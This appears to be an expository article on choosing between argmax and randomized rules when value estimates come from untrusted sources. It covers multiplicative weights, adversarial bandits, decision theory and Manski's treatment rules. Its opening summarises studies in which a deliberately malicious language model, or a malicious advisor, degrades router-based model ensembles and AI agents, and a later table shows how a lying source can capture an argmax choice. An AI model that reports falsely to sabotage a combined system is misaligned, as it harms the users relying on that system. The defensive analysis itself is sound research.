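# Probability matching or argmax: choosing between options when the value estimates come from untrusted sources

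## The choice rules and the kinds of distrust

Argmax and probability matching are two rules for choosing among options whose values are only estimated. Argmax means always choosing the option with the highest estimate, while probability matching means choosing at random, with better odds for options that look better. If the sources are honest, the randomness mostly looks wasteful. The comparison gets harder when some estimates come from a party that may be mistaken, self-interested or hostile, because anyone who can push an option's estimate to the top controls the argmax choice.

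Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, studied a case of this kind with AI models. They took five copies of a small open language model, each fine-tuned for a different field, and added a sixth that they had prompted, steered or trained to answer wrongly or unsafely. They then combined the six under eight different schemes. The schemes that used a router, a program that sends each question to the model it ranks highest, did worst. Average performance across ten benchmarks fell by up to 22 percent with one router and up to 35 percent with the other. In the second router's worst result, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74 percent to 26 percent. Average performance did not fall under a scheme that averaged all six models' predictions for each next word, because each model had only a small influence on the result.

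Yang and colleagues also tried picking at random between a router's two top-ranked models. Adding the malicious model had lowered the score on the mathematics problems from 58 percent to 42 percent, and the random pick raised it only to 46 percent. On coding problems, the random pick made the results worse.

In *Under the Influence* (2026), AI agents did significantly worse at their tasks when an advisor was malicious, and the agents that did well unaided were not reliably better at resisting the bad advice. On average, the agents estimated that the maliciously advised actions had negative value, so a sound estimate was not enough to protect the choice. Argmax also has a problem of its own. As *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) puts it, "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one."

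### The rules

A *source* is anyone or anything that reports how good an option is, such as a forecaster, an AI model, a scoring program or a human rater. The number it reports is a *value estimate*. The *argmax rule* always picks the option, or follows the source, with the highest current estimate. When the source is a program that scores AI outputs, its estimate is called a *proxy score*, and how good the output really is is called the *true reward*.

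Most of the theory concerns choices that repeat. Let a learner choose among $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds. Write $x_{k,t}$ for what option $k$ was truly worth in round $t$, and $I_t$ for the option the learner chose. *Regret* is then

$$R_T = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(x_{k,t} - x_{I_t,t}\right),$$

or how much worse the learner did in total than the best single option, held from start to finish, would have done. When the learner picks among sources, the comparison is with the best single source. Low regret is compatible with a terrible result, if every option was terrible. *Minimax regret* selects the rule that makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be.

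The randomized rules differ in what the learner keeps track of. Under *multiplicative weights*, the learner keeps a weight for each source, shrinks it by a factor when the source errs, and follows a source drawn in proportion to the weights. *EXP3* is the version for a learner who sees only the result of the option actually chosen. Under *Thompson sampling*, the learner draws one value for each option from current beliefs about it and takes the option with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows how little separates this from the greedy approach: the greedy learner plugs in the average of those beliefs where the Thompson sampler plugs in a random draw, and both then maximize. *Soft selection* means choosing among scored options with probability proportional to the exponential of the score $u$ times a sharpness setting $\lambda$:

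$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

Economists use the same formula to model people's noisy choices, as in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024). With scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and a sharpness of 5, the better option gets 73 percent of the probability. At a sharpness of zero the scores make no difference, and as the sharpness grows the rule approaches argmax.

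### Three things called probability matching

In psychology, probability matching means making guesses in the same proportions as the outcomes. In the standard experiment, a lamp shows red on 70 percent of trials and green on the rest, in random order, and a person earns a little money for each correct guess. Always guessing red is right 70 percent of the time. Guessing red on 70 percent of trials and green on 30 percent is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Someone who guesses red with probability $q$ is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4$q$, so always guessing red is best. For a lamp that shows red with probability $p$ (at least one half), matching lowers the chance of a correct guess by $(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is 12 percentage points here and never more than 12.5.

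Thompson sampling, which the statistician William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is also called probability matching. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines it as choosing each action with the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the optimal one. This differs from copying observed frequencies, as *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes. In the lamp example, suppose a learner who began with no leaning has seen 7 reds in 10 trials. The chance that red is the more common colour is about 89 percent, so a Thompson sampler guesses red about 89 percent of the time. After 70 reds in 100 trials, that chance is above 99.9 percent and the sampler almost always guesses red, while a person who copies frequencies still guesses red 70 percent of the time and will continue to do so as long as the proportion of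 reds stays the same.

Much depends on whether "best" means best on average or right on this occasion. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* gives the example of guessing the sex of a stranger with long hair. If 80 percent of women and 30 percent of men have long hair, and there are equal numbers of each, the stranger is a woman with probability 0.73. A maximizer guesses "woman" every time, and a matcher guesses it 73 percent of the time. More experience with hair length won't move that probability towards 1, because the remaining uncertainty is about this particular stranger.

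"Probability matching" also covers sampling by weight or by share of support. In multiplicative weights, an expert's chance of being chosen is her weight divided by the total, and *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) points out that strategic experts will care about this chance. Sources with weights of 6, 3 and 1 are chosen with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The weights summarize past performance, and using them doesn't require believing that the heaviest source has a 60 percent chance of being the best. Similarly, following the vote of one randomly drawn rater gives an option with 30 percent of the votes a 30 percent chance of being chosen.

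### Is matching a mistake?

Many people fail to maximize on the lamp task and similar tasks. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 American adults, respondents predicted ten draws from a reshuffled deck of seven 1s and three 2s. Only 36 percent predicted a 1 every time, and 30 percent maximized on a similar dice question. Language models simulating the same respondents always maximized. Not everyone who fails to maximize is matching. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022), people chose between two shapes for pay over 240 trials. By the end, 5 of 20 were maximizing, 6 fell between matching and maximizing, and 9 were matching or choosing at random. With three shapes, 12 of 20 maximized. Baboons maximized in both versions, at least when a wrong choice meant losing their food pellet.

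Many people who match probabilities decide, on reflection, that they chose the wrong strategy. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes a game with ten pairs of cups, in which rolls of a die with seven green faces and three red ones had determined which cup in each pair hid a coin. Over 40 percent of the people who matched later picked "always green" as the strategy that would earn more. Koehler and James see matching as the strategy that comes to mind first. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, see it instead as a by-product of looking for patterns, and they found that matchers did better than maximizers when the sequence did contain a pattern. But *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009) found just as much matching among people who had no way to find or exploit a pattern. The disagreement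 is about where the habit comes from and whether it helps in other settings, since in a truly random sequence with a fixed 70/30 split, matching earns less than always choosing the more likely option.

But that verdict depends on two conditions of the lamp task: the guesser plays alone and can be wrong without serious harm. Saldana and colleagues mention Brennan and Lo's evolutionary argument, in which the second condition doesn't hold. If every animal in a population makes the choice that usually works, the population dies out the first time that choice fails.

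Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, drop the first condition. Several searchers race to a treasure, and those who arrive first share it. They all have the same satnav, which points the right way with probability $p$. A lone searcher with one try should follow the pointer whenever it is more accurate than a random guess. With many rivals, however, a searcher who follows it to the treasure has to share with everyone else who did. In the limit of many searchers, the only stable arrangement is for each to follow the pointer with probability exactly $p$. If the others follow it more often than that, a searcher can expect a larger share by going elsewhere, and if they follow it less often, by following it. With five searchers, four possible routes and $p = 0.5$, each searcher follows the pointer 53 percent of the time.

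### How far to distrust a source

The mildest problem is honest noise: the source reports what it believes and is sometimes wrong. Its errors aren't aimed at anyone.

A self-interested source usually wants the decision maker to believe it or hire it again. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) gives the example of a learner who invites one weather forecaster a day from a pool, where each forecaster tries to maximize the chance of the next invitation. Suppose the learner judges forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who believes rain has a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so but only 0.30 for announcing rain with certainty, so she exaggerates. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, look for learning rules that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning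 that each expert does best by reporting her true beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, proved that under the distance penalty no learning rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee that regret per round shrinks to zero when the experts are selfish.

A hostile source wants the decision maker to lose, and what it knows matters a great deal. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) gives the usual distinction between an *oblivious adversary*, which fixes every move in advance, and an *adaptive adversary*, which can react to what the learner has done so far. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that even regret becomes hard to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because different choices would have provoked different moves.

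Both of these opponents must act before the learner makes its random draw for the current round, but some attackers can act afterwards. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who falsifies results to keep a learner away from the best option. An attacker who sees each choice before acting needs to tamper only in rounds when the learner picks that option, and against some learners the total falsification grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. An attacker who has to commit beforehand must falsify the best option's result in every round. Randomizing therefore helps only when the attacker can't see the draw before acting. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) ensures this by having the attacker falsify results after the learner sets the probabilities but before it draws. The *corruption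 budget* is the total amount of falsification available to the attacker.

Some real attackers can see the draw. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a malicious user of a recommendation system, who sees the recommendation before deciding what false feedback to leave.

### What the decision maker gets to see

How well a learning rule can handle untrustworthy reports depends on the feedback. The easiest case is when the decision maker later sees the true outcomes. For example, a forecaster who lied about the chance of rain has a worse record once the day's weather is known. Multiplicative weights is designed for settings where the learner sees how every source would have done, and EXP3 for settings where it sees only the result of the option it chose.

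In a worse case, an untrusted party can also alter the outcomes reported to the learner. These forged rewards are easy to confuse with real rewards chosen by an adversary. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) separates the two, because the learner actually receives the rewards an adversary chooses and is right to care about them, whereas a forged reward is a reported value that differs from what the learner received. When rewards are forged, regret has to count the true ones, as Wang and colleagues' definition does, even though the learner never sees them.

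Sometimes a company picks one of a hundred AI-written answers by its proxy score, ships it, and never finds out how good it was. Without observed outcomes, the sources build up no track record to weight them by, so any protection has to come from the form of the choice rule.

A rule's *exploitability* is how much a source can gain, or make the decision maker lose, by reporting falsely. Suppose five models propose actions worth 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and report those values accurately on a scale from 0 to 1. A sixth model proposes an action worth 0. It has access to the rule and the other reports, and can report any value on the scale.

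| Rule | Expected value if the sixth model is truthful | Expected value under its most damaging report | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Take the second-highest report | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Soft selection, sharpness 5 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Pick any of the six at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A report of 0.75 from the sixth model defeats the otherwise promising rule of taking the second-highest report, so exploitability has to be defined by the most damaging report against each rule. Yang and colleagues' measure of impact, the drop in performance when a malicious model joins, is close to exploitability but probably understates it, since they did not tailor their malicious models to the schemes they tested. The ignorant draw at the bottom of the table is immune to lies because it ignores all reports, but it gives up 0.30 in the honest case. With these numbers,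 soft selection beats argmax on average only if the chance of a lie is above about 26 percent.

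## Whether randomizing can be rational in a single choice

There is a short argument that, in a one-off decision, choosing at random can never beat argmax. It has three premises. The decision maker holds a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world, with probability $p(s)$ for state $s$. She values a choice at its expected value. And her way of choosing has no effect on which state is the real one. If option $i$ is worth $u_i(s)$ in state $s$ and has expected value $V_i$, then picking each option $i$ with probability $q_i$ is worth

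$$\sum_s p(s)\sum_i q_i\,u_i(s) = \sum_i q_i V_i \le \max_i V_i.$$

The expected value of randomizing between options is a weighted average of their expected values, so it can't exceed that of the best option. If two options have expected values of 0.8 and 0.6, choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected value of 0.7. Randomizing between tied options does no harm, but Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that even then rationality never requires it.

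The argument also applies to games. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) considers a rock-paper-scissors player who thinks her opponent slightly favours rock. If she estimates the chances as 36 percent rock, 32 percent paper and 32 percent scissors, then she expects always playing paper to win 36 percent of the time and lose 32 percent, while playing at random would win and lose equally often. So any case for randomizing has to show that one of the argument's premises fails.

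### An opponent who knows the rule but not the coin

Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0.5, and an opponent who knows the decision maker's rule can set one of them to zero before she acts. If her rule is to take a fixed option, whether the better or the worse one, the opponent sets that option to zero and she gets 0.

Now suppose she takes the better option with probability $p$, using a coin flip that the opponent can't predict. She expects $0.5(1-p)$ if the opponent destroys the better option and $p$ if it destroys the worse one. She maximizes the smaller of these amounts by making them equal, at $p = 1/3$, which gives her an expected 1/3 whatever the opponent does. The premise about the state of the world fails here because her rule affects what the opponent destroys.

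The trap justifies randomizing, but not probability matching. Before the opponent moves, the option worth 1 is certain to be the best, so someone who chooses each option with the probability that it is best always picks that one, and gets 0 when the opponent destroys it. Choosing in proportion to value, with probability 2/3 on the better option, guarantees only 1/6, less than the 1/4 guaranteed by a fair coin. The less valuable option should get the higher probability, because the opponent does more damage by destroying the better one.

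The opponent knows the decision maker's rule, which is a problem for the Bayesian reply that she should form a belief about the opponent and maximize. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the opponent will destroy the better option, that option is worth 0.4 to her, which is more than 1/3, so her rule tells her to take it. The opponent then destroys it every time, so her 60 percent estimate was wrong. Icard excludes such cases when stating the argument for argmax because they violate its assumption that the choice has no causal influence on the state.

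If there is no opponent, the mixture earns 2/3, while argmax earns 1. If the opponent exists with probability $h$, the expected payoff is $1-h$ for argmax and $(2-h)/3$ for the mixture, so argmax is better whenever $h$ is below one half. No other mixture improves on the better of these two. A slight suspicion of sabotage is therefore not enough to justify randomizing in this game.

Randomizing protects the decision maker because her opponent can't predict her choice. Her own uncertainty about what she will do is a side effect. Zollman makes this point about a philosophers' puzzle, Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and waits for her there. A coin toss that Death can't foresee raises her chance of survival from zero to one half, but going to Aleppo for certain would be at least as good if she could hide the plan. Zollman also describes a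 1949 result by Bellman and Blackwell, who showed that a player in a simplified poker game can bluff just as well by letting her hidden card decide when to bluff as by randomizing. A secret fixed rule can replace a coin toss, at least until the opponent learns the rule.

Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller should pay for the coin. *Dicing with death* discusses a version by Arif Ahmed in which the toss costs a small fee. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and Death has already gone to one of the cities. A traveller who thinks the two cities equally likely already gives herself a 50 percent chance of surviving if she stays where she is, so the theory seems to imply that she shouldn't pay. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu, 2018) defends the theory against this supposed counterexample. The dispute doesn't carry over to the trap game if the opponent reads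 the rule before acting, because the rule then causes the opponent's move.

Forgetfulness can also make randomizing worthwhile, since the argument for argmax assumes that the decision maker can carry out the best plan. Zollman retells the case of a professor who should turn just after the second of two identical barns but can't remember whether she has already passed one. Turning after the second barn is worth 3, turning after the first 0, and never turning 1. If she always turns at a barn, she gets 0, but if she turns with probability 1/4 at each barn, she expects 9/8, which is more than she gets by never turning. Icard shows that randomizing also helps in many tasks where an agent receives more data than it can store.

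### When value is not a plain average

Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, challenges the premise about expected value with an imaginary disease, x-pox. One of two treatments saves everyone who receives it and the other saves no one, and there is a 70 percent chance that treatment *b* is the one that works. A planner who maximizes the expected share of survivors follows argmax and gives *b* to everybody, which carries a 30 percent chance of human extinction.

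Suppose the planner instead values the logarithm of the share who survive, which makes extinction infinitely bad. If a share $\delta$ receives *b*, she maximizes

$$0.7\log\delta + 0.3\log(1-\delta),$$

and the best $\delta$ is 0.7. This is exactly probability matching. It is also a peculiarity of the logarithm. With $-1/s^2$ as the value of a survival rate $s$, another function that Manski considers, the best share for *b* is about 57 percent.

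The planner here divides the population rather than tossing a coin. Under the 70/30 split, either 70 percent or 30 percent of people survive. If she instead chose one treatment for everybody at random, with those same odds, humanity's chance of survival would be 58 percent, the same as a matcher's success rate in the lamp task. With argmax it would be 70 percent. Brennan and Lo's evolutionary argument also depends on dividing a population.

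In some decision theories, tossing a coin between two options can be better than choosing either one. Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to good or bad outcomes according to their attitude to risk. In Zollman's example, a risk-loving agent values two gambles at about 1.4 and 1.8, but a roughly even lottery between them at about 2.4. Once the coin lands, however, she holds a gamble she values less than the toss, so she would rather toss again. A parent who tosses a coin to be fair between a daughter's softball game and a son's concert has a similar problem, because after the toss one child has lost.

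A dissenting article in the philosophy journal *Problemos*, *Atsitiktiniai sprendimai kaip racionalūs sprendimai* ("Random decisions as rational decisions"), argues for tossing a coin because it softens any regret people feel later. That could be a good reason, but if reducing regret is valuable, tossing the coin is a separate option with its own payoff, and choosing it is ordinary maximizing.

### When only bounds are known

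The remaining premise is that the decision maker has a single probability distribution, but often she has nothing so precise. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes "incredible certitude", his term for the habit of making exact predictions from assumptions that can't support them. Data and credible assumptions together often yield only a range.

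Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, works out what to do with such a range under minimax regret. A safe option is worth $a$. A new one is worth somewhere between $L$ and $U$, with $L < a < U$. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the population gets the new option. If the new option is as good as possible, the regret is $(1-\delta)(U-a)$, because the people left on the safe option missed out. If it is as bad as possible, the regret is $\delta(a-L)$. The first amount falls as $\delta$ grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

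$$\delta^* = \frac{U-a}{U-L}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $L = 0.2$ and $U = 0.9$, the new option gets 57 percent.

| Plan | Regret if the new option is worth 0.9 | Regret if it is worth 0.2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the safe option | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Everyone gets the new option | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 57 percent get the new option | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The fraction is calculated only from the bounds and changes with them. It is not the probability that the new option is better. In one of Manski's examples, a new school programme starts with 32.5 percent of students. As each year's results narrow the bounds, its share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent.

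The formula also assumes that the bounds are sound. Suppose the new option is really worth 0.2 and could never have been worth more than 0.5, but its promoter falsely persuades the planner that it might reach 0.9. The formula then gives the option 57 percent when it should get nothing, and the planner loses 0.17. That is still less than the 0.30 the planner would lose by backing the option with the highest upper bound.

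### Objections to minimax regret

Someone who worries about bad outcomes might prefer *maximin*, the rule of choosing whatever makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In the example above, the worst result is 0.5 with the safe option and 0.2 with the new one, so maximin keeps everyone on the safe option, even if the new one might be worth a thousand. Manski calls the rule "ultra-conservative". *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that in a large class of problems a maximin planner can keep the status quo without looking at the data.

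Against a real opponent, though, maximin does better. In the trap game, maximin chooses the better option with probability $p = 1/3$, while minimax regret chooses it with probability $2/3$. If the opponent destroys the better option, the best remaining choice is worth only 0.5, so the regret is $0.5p$. If it destroys the worse option, the regret is $1-p$. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, where the opponent can hold the decision maker to an expected 1/6, half the 1/3 that maximin guarantees. A poor result causes little regret when the alternatives are also poor, and here the opponent makes them poor. Minimax regret makes more sense when the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than from someone choosing the state to do harm.

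Another objection is that minimax regret can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the new option will turn out to be worth either 0.2 or 0.9, and someone adds a decoy worth 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. The decoy gets no share of the population, but the new option's share falls from 57 percent to 14 percent, and the safe option gets the rest. The share falls because the decoy would have been the best choice in the first case, which raises the regret of choosing the new option there from 0.3 to 0.6.

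Minimax regret has a serious weakness for a planner who takes proposals from untrusted sources. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable option. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) notes that rankings by expected value or by worst-case expected value don't change in this way.

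The most important objection for a single choice is that the planner in these examples divides a population. Manski distinguishes his fractional rules from mixed strategies, in which a random device picks the action. If 57 percent of a large population gets the new option, regret is at most 0.17. But for one person who tosses a 57/43 coin once, 0.17 is only an average over the ways the coin could land. Afterwards she has one option, and her regret may be 0.3 or 0.4. She also faces Zollman's problem of wanting to toss again.

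Some choices can't be divided. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions, where governments could apply different rules to different emitters but everyone would still share one climate. Where division is possible, people may object that it is unfair to treat identical people differently. Manski replies that they all had the same chance beforehand, as in a draft lottery or a randomized medical trial.

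### When the best rule has to randomize

So far the bounds have been known exactly. Usually the decision maker has a noisy estimate, and even a perfect estimate would leave some doubt because the study measured a slightly different population or outcome. Econometricians call this second kind of doubt *partial identification*. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a clean result for a simple case. A study estimates an effect with standard error $\sigma$, and the effect that matters lies within $k$ of the one that the study measures. If

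$$k \le \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25\,\sigma,$$

the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. There is no coin, and the planner ignores the extra doubt altogether. Above that threshold, the planner has to randomize for some estimates, at least among rules that respond to the estimate in a regular way.

A formula in Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) helps to explain why noisier data make deliberate randomization unnecessary. One optimal rule is to add random noise to the estimate and adopt the policy if the total is positive. In Qiu and Stoye's case, the added noise has variance $2k^2/\pi - \sigma^2$. The data's own noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, already makes the decision partly random, so the planner adds only enough to bring the total variance to $2k^2/\pi$. When $\sigma^2$ reaches that threshold, the planner adds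 no noise.

With $\sigma = 1$, $k = 2$ and an estimate of 0.5, Yata's rule gives a 66 percent probability of adopting the policy. Another optimal rule, whose probability rises linearly with the estimate, gives 63 percent. For an estimate of 2, the probabilities are 95 and 100 percent. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules are optimal in such cases, and they recommend the linear rule because it randomizes over the smallest range of estimates.

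Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian education subsidy, asking whether the government should raise the ability score that students need to qualify. In five of nine scenarios, the rule keeps the required score unchanged. In the other four, it raises the score with a probability between 6 and 24 percent. They concede that the application requires taking some assumptions on faith, and that prescribing randomization so widely may be controversial.

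Whether a planner should randomize also depends on exactly how the planner measures regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that a planner who minimizes the worst average of *squared* regret always divides the population, however small $k$ is. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) considers a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, and finds that every rule is optimal under common sampling schemes, so the criterion cannot be used to choose among them. A planner who has a set of probability distributions rather than one can find randomizing optimal both before and after seeing the data, but *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) shows that the optimal rules generally differ between the two cases. These differences make it hard to treat any particular fraction as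 rationally required.

### Softer priorities in effective altruism

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, have had an informal version of this debate. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gavin argues that the community talks as if everybody should work on the top-ranked cause but wisely doesn't behave that way. Gavin recommends something like soft selection for the community as a whole, with people spreading their effort widely at first and concentrating it as they learn more. Gavin's reasons are that causes have diminishing returns, the best option may not be on the list yet, and people waste years if they switch whenever the ranking changes.

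Most of these are good reasons to spread effort out, but they don't refute the argument for argmax. Suppose $n$ people achieve $10\sqrt{n}$ in one cause and $8\sqrt{n}$ in another. A hundred people achieve 100 if they all join the first cause and about 128 if they split 61 to 39. The split is the plan with the highest value, and finding it takes no randomness. There is also no reason to expect the exponential formula to produce those shares, which depend on how quickly returns diminish. Gavin concedes much of this, granting that the analogy with the formal method is inexact, that argmax can work for a small donor deciding where to put a little more money, and that one can always rescue argmax by maximizing over whole portfolios or decision procedures. The argument about exploration is different, because trying a lower-ranked option helps only if there will be later choices to improve.

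## Multiplicative weights when true outcomes are seen

Suppose a decision maker consults the same sources many times and learns after each round how well each one did, including those she didn't follow. The obvious form of argmax here is *follow-the-leader*, which always follows the source with the smallest total loss so far. Like every other rule that doesn't randomize, it can fail badly.

### Why no deterministic rule is safe

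Suppose there are two sources, and a source loses 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. A deterministic rule computes each choice from the record so far, so an opponent who knows the rule can compute it too. In every round, the opponent makes the chosen source wrong and the other one right. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$. The two sources' losses add up to $T$, so the better source has lost at most $T/2$, and the learner's regret is at least $T/2$. With $N$ sources, the same strategy makes the regret at least $T(1-1/N)$, so the regret per round never falls below $1-1/N$, however long the game lasts.

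An opponent who can simulate the rule can write out the whole damaging sequence in advance, without watching the game. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a very simple sequence that defeats follow-the-leader. One source has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round on, the source with the lower total loss so far is always the one that loses 1. Over 1,000 rounds, each source loses about 500, and follow-the-leader loses about 1,000.

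### The algorithm

Multiplicative weights, which many authors call Hedge or exponential weights, works as follows for $N$ sources whose losses lie between 0 and 1.

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Draw one source, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and follow it.
3. Observe the loss of every source.
4. Multiply each source's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss in this round, and go back to step 2.

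The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how much an error reduces a source's weight. A source with total loss $L$ has weight $e^{-\eta L}$, so the rule is soft selection with score $-L$ and sharpness $\eta$. As $\eta$ grows, the rule approaches follow-the-leader.

Here are four rounds with three sources, A, B and C. The learning rate is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so each error halves the weight of the source that made it.

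| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Chance of following A, B, C | Wrong in this round | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | B | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, ½, 1 | 40%, 20%, 40% | C | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1, ½, ½ | 50%, 25%, 25% | A and C | 0.75 |
| 4 | ½, ½, ¼ | 40%, 40%, 20% | B and C | 0.60 |

The learner's expected total loss is 2.08. The best source, A, was wrong once, so the expected regret is 1.08. In round 5 the learner will follow A with probability 57 percent, B with 29 percent, and C, which has been wrong three times out of four, with 14 percent.

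### The regret bound

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t$ at the start of each round $t$. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability of following source $i$ in round $t$, and $h_t$ the learner's expected loss in that round. Let $H$ be the sum of all the $h_t$, and $L^*$ the total loss of the best source.

The final total is at least as large as the weight of the best source alone, so $W_{T+1} \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$. On the other hand, the total shrinks whenever the learner expects to lose:

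$$W_{t+1} = W_t \sum_i p_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}} \le W_t\, e^{-\eta h_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

The equality is just step 4. The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits how far the average of $e^{-\eta \ell}$ can exceed its value at the average loss when losses lie between 0 and 1. The total starts at $N$, so after $T$ rounds

$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le W_{T+1} \le N e^{-\eta H + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

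$$H - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term $\ln N/\eta$ is the price of learning slowly, and $\eta T/8$ is the price of overreacting to each result. They are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which makes their sum as small as possible:

$$H - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With 10 sources and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or roughly one extra error per hundred rounds. The learning rate is then 0.043, so a single error reduces a source's weight by only about 4 percent. Increasing the number of sources to 1,000 raises the bound only to 186.

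The exact learning rate doesn't matter much. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends a rate half as large, which raises the guarantee in this example from 107 to 134. A rate twice as large would also raise it to 134. A learner who doesn't know how long the game will last can lower the rate each round. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) gives a guarantee of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 152 here, for the rate $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ in round $t$. This guarantee holds no matter when the game stops.

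The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. Sources can be incompetent or hostile, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses that they may change their behaviour during the game. The proof does assume that nobody can adjust a round's losses after seeing the learner's draw. It also compares the learner only with what the sources actually did, which matters once they adapt to the learner.

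The bound applies to the expected loss, so a learner's actual loss can be higher if her draws are unlucky. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance that it exceeds the expected loss by more than 122 is at most 5 percent. She can avoid this risk if the choice is divisible. An investor who splits her money among advisers in proportion to their weights gets exactly the average loss $h_t$ without randomizing. The argument against deterministic rules therefore applies only when the learner must choose a single source each round.

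### How much better could another rule do?

No rule can improve much on this guarantee in the worst case. Suppose every source is wrong half the time, independently and at random. The learner then expects to lose $T/2$ whatever rule she uses. Each source's total loss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$, and when $N$ and $T$ are large, the luckiest of the $N$ sources loses about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ less than $T/2$. This gap is every rule's expected regret, and it matches the guarantee, including the constant.

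With 10 sources and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest source's total loss is about 77 below average. No rule can guarantee regret lower than that, and multiplicative weights guarantees regret of at most 107. No source in this example is hostile, and the regret comes only from not having followed the one that was lucky.

Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, confirm that $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ is the right leading term as the number of sources grows. With few sources, the guarantee can be somewhat better. Thomas Cover showed in 1966 that the best possible guarantee for two sources that always disagree is about $0.40\sqrt{T}$, which Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024) use as a benchmark in *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning*. Over 10,000 rounds, that guarantee is 40, compared with 59 for multiplicative weights. According to *An explicit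 solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026), Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved that no rule in the multiplicative-weights family attains the best constant.

The perfect rule is hard to find. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (2026) solves the game for five sources and a known number of rounds, in the limit of a long game. With up to four sources, the opponent can play optimally by ranking the sources and then tossing a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones will be right. Calder and Drenska prove that with six or more, no fixed pattern of this kind is optimal in every position. They also show that when one source is far ahead in a game that ends at a random time, the best learner's chance of following any other source shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. Even a learner who is preparing for the worst therefore ends up close to argmax once the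 lead is large enough.

### Votes on a yes-or-no question

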